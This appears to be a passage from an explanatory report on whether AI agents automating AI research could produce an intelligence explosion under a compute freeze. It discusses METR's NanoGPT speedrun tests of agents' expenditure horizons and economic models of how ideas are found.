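Cunningham and Shetty leave out experiment compute and assume that finding one apple does not affect the others. They add that, in practice, human discoveries create new openings for agents. Even so, the model explains how agents can make real improvements to AI software without producing an explosion.

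### What agents have achieved so far

METR defined an expenditure horizon as the budget at which agents and people achieve the same improvement, and beyond which agents fall behind. In July 2026 it published tests on the NanoGPT speedrun. The agents started from record 78, with 32 H100 chips available and budgets of up to $10,000 per run. METR compared their results with its estimate that people need about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed.

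GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 achieved about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, which METR converts to expenditure horizons of $2,300 and $3,300. People had put in roughly $250,000 of labour to reach the current record.

The horizons are rough estimates. The horizon of Opus 4.8 would be $120 if people needed only $1,000 for each 1%, and $14,400 if they needed $10,000. It is better established that the improvements are small. The contest's maintainer would accept changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. He rejected some of the other changes as brittle, such as freezing part of the network just before the end of training.

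Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs. By contrast, two leading human contributors had each spent only about $3,000–4,000 on chips for all their records, and one said ideas were the bottleneck, not compute. METR blames part of the agents' spending on an inefficient setup. Under a freeze on total compute, agents that rely on trial and error would be much less useful than agents that think carefully before each test.

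The tests no longer cover the best models. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, and newer models have appeared since. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends, which would directly affect the horizon.

Laboratories are nevertheless using agents much more. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for coding inference had grown 100-fold. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become far more valuable in research.

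They think research spending on inference is still small compared with spending on staff and experiments. If inference's share keeps growing, the loop they describe should get stronger.

Growing use is compatible with METR's results, because an agent can be useful for many short tasks that people choose for it and still find few improvements in a program that people have already optimised heavily. The OpenAI figure shows only how much the company uses AI for coding, while the NanoGPT tests measure what agents discover alone. The OpenAI figure also doesn't show how useful agents would be at constant compute, because the company's compute was growing.

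### What AI labour changes in each account of ideas

In a finite pool, AI researchers find the same ideas as people, but sooner. The pool in the previous section had 1,000x of improvement left, and people needed ten years to get 240x of it. With eight times the research effort, the same gain would take 15 months, and little improvement would remain after that. An endless pool can support an explosion, but only if its return to research is high enough.

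METR found surprisingly little sign of depletion in NanoGPT. As contestants cut training time from about 3 minutes to 1.5, the labour needed for each further 1% improvement stayed roughly constant, which implies a β close to 0. With β that low, even a weak feedback loop would accelerate. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range, and much of the evidence comes from a language model's rough estimates of how long each contribution took.

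If ideas come from recombination, AI removes much of the limit on how many combinations a laboratory can think through, but compute still limits how many it can test. If experiment compute stays constant, considering a thousand times as many combinations yields more good ones only if the laboratory also gets better at choosing which to test.

Better prediction of which experiments will succeed could make up for a compute freeze for a while, but the gain is limited because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. In one example that Cunningham and Shetty collected, the researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to a small training program, and about 20 of them helped. With perfect prediction, all 700 tests could have succeeded, 35 times as many. The chip stock has recently grown 3.3x a year, so a 35-fold gain would match about three years of growth in experiment compute.

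AI is already getting better at such choices. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. If models can eventually predict results without running the experiment, labour will replace compute. Such predictions are most likely to succeed for combinations that resemble ones already tested, and least likely for those that work only at a scale nobody has tried.

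Testing many more combinations may also improve the best one only modestly. In Jones's model, quality has a thin, exponential tail. If the best of a million tested recipes has a quality of 13.8, testing a thousand times as many raises it to 20.7, a gain of 50%, and the next thousandfold increase adds only 33%. With Kortum's fat tail and a k of 1, each thousandfold increase would make the best recipe about a thousand times better. The same amount of AI labour could therefore produce a modest improvement or an explosion, depending on how common extremely good recipes are.

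In the adjacent possible, finding one idea can bring others within reach. Suppose agents start with 20 ideas within reach, and each idea they find adds m more on average. If m is 0.5, they eventually find an average of 40 ideas, and if m is 0.9, they find 200. If m is 1 or more, the average total has no limit. The early flattening in METR's tests would be most misleading in this case, because one deep discovery could give the agents a fresh supply of easy improvements.

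AI would also move faster along chains of ideas, but experiments would still take time. If ten steps must be done in sequence, and each requires three months of thinking and one month of experiments, people need 40 months. AI that thinks 30 times as fast needs about 11 months, ten of them for experiments. Running more copies of the AI would not shorten this, but faster experiments would. Under a freeze, faster experiments would have to come from better algorithms or from giving each experiment more of the available chips.

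Compute gates can stop a takeoff even when every other part of the model allows it. In the extreme case, where algorithms help only until A reaches T, researchers who start from a tenth of T can improve capability at most tenfold. In the earlier example, that took human researchers a little over eight years. AI working eight times as fast would take about one year, after which no further algorithm would help. The acceleration might look like an intelligence explosion until shortly before it ended.

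A later freeze would raise that ceiling. The ceiling is T², so if training runs grow 4x a year, waiting two years makes them 16 times larger and the maximum capability 256 times higher. Real gates are probably more gradual, and AI researchers could look for methods suited to the frozen scale. But if many good algorithms need more compute than is available today, a freeze that begins after AI has taken over research, at a much larger scale, could allow a long takeoff. If compute froze at today's scale, the same researchers might run out of useful ideas much sooner.
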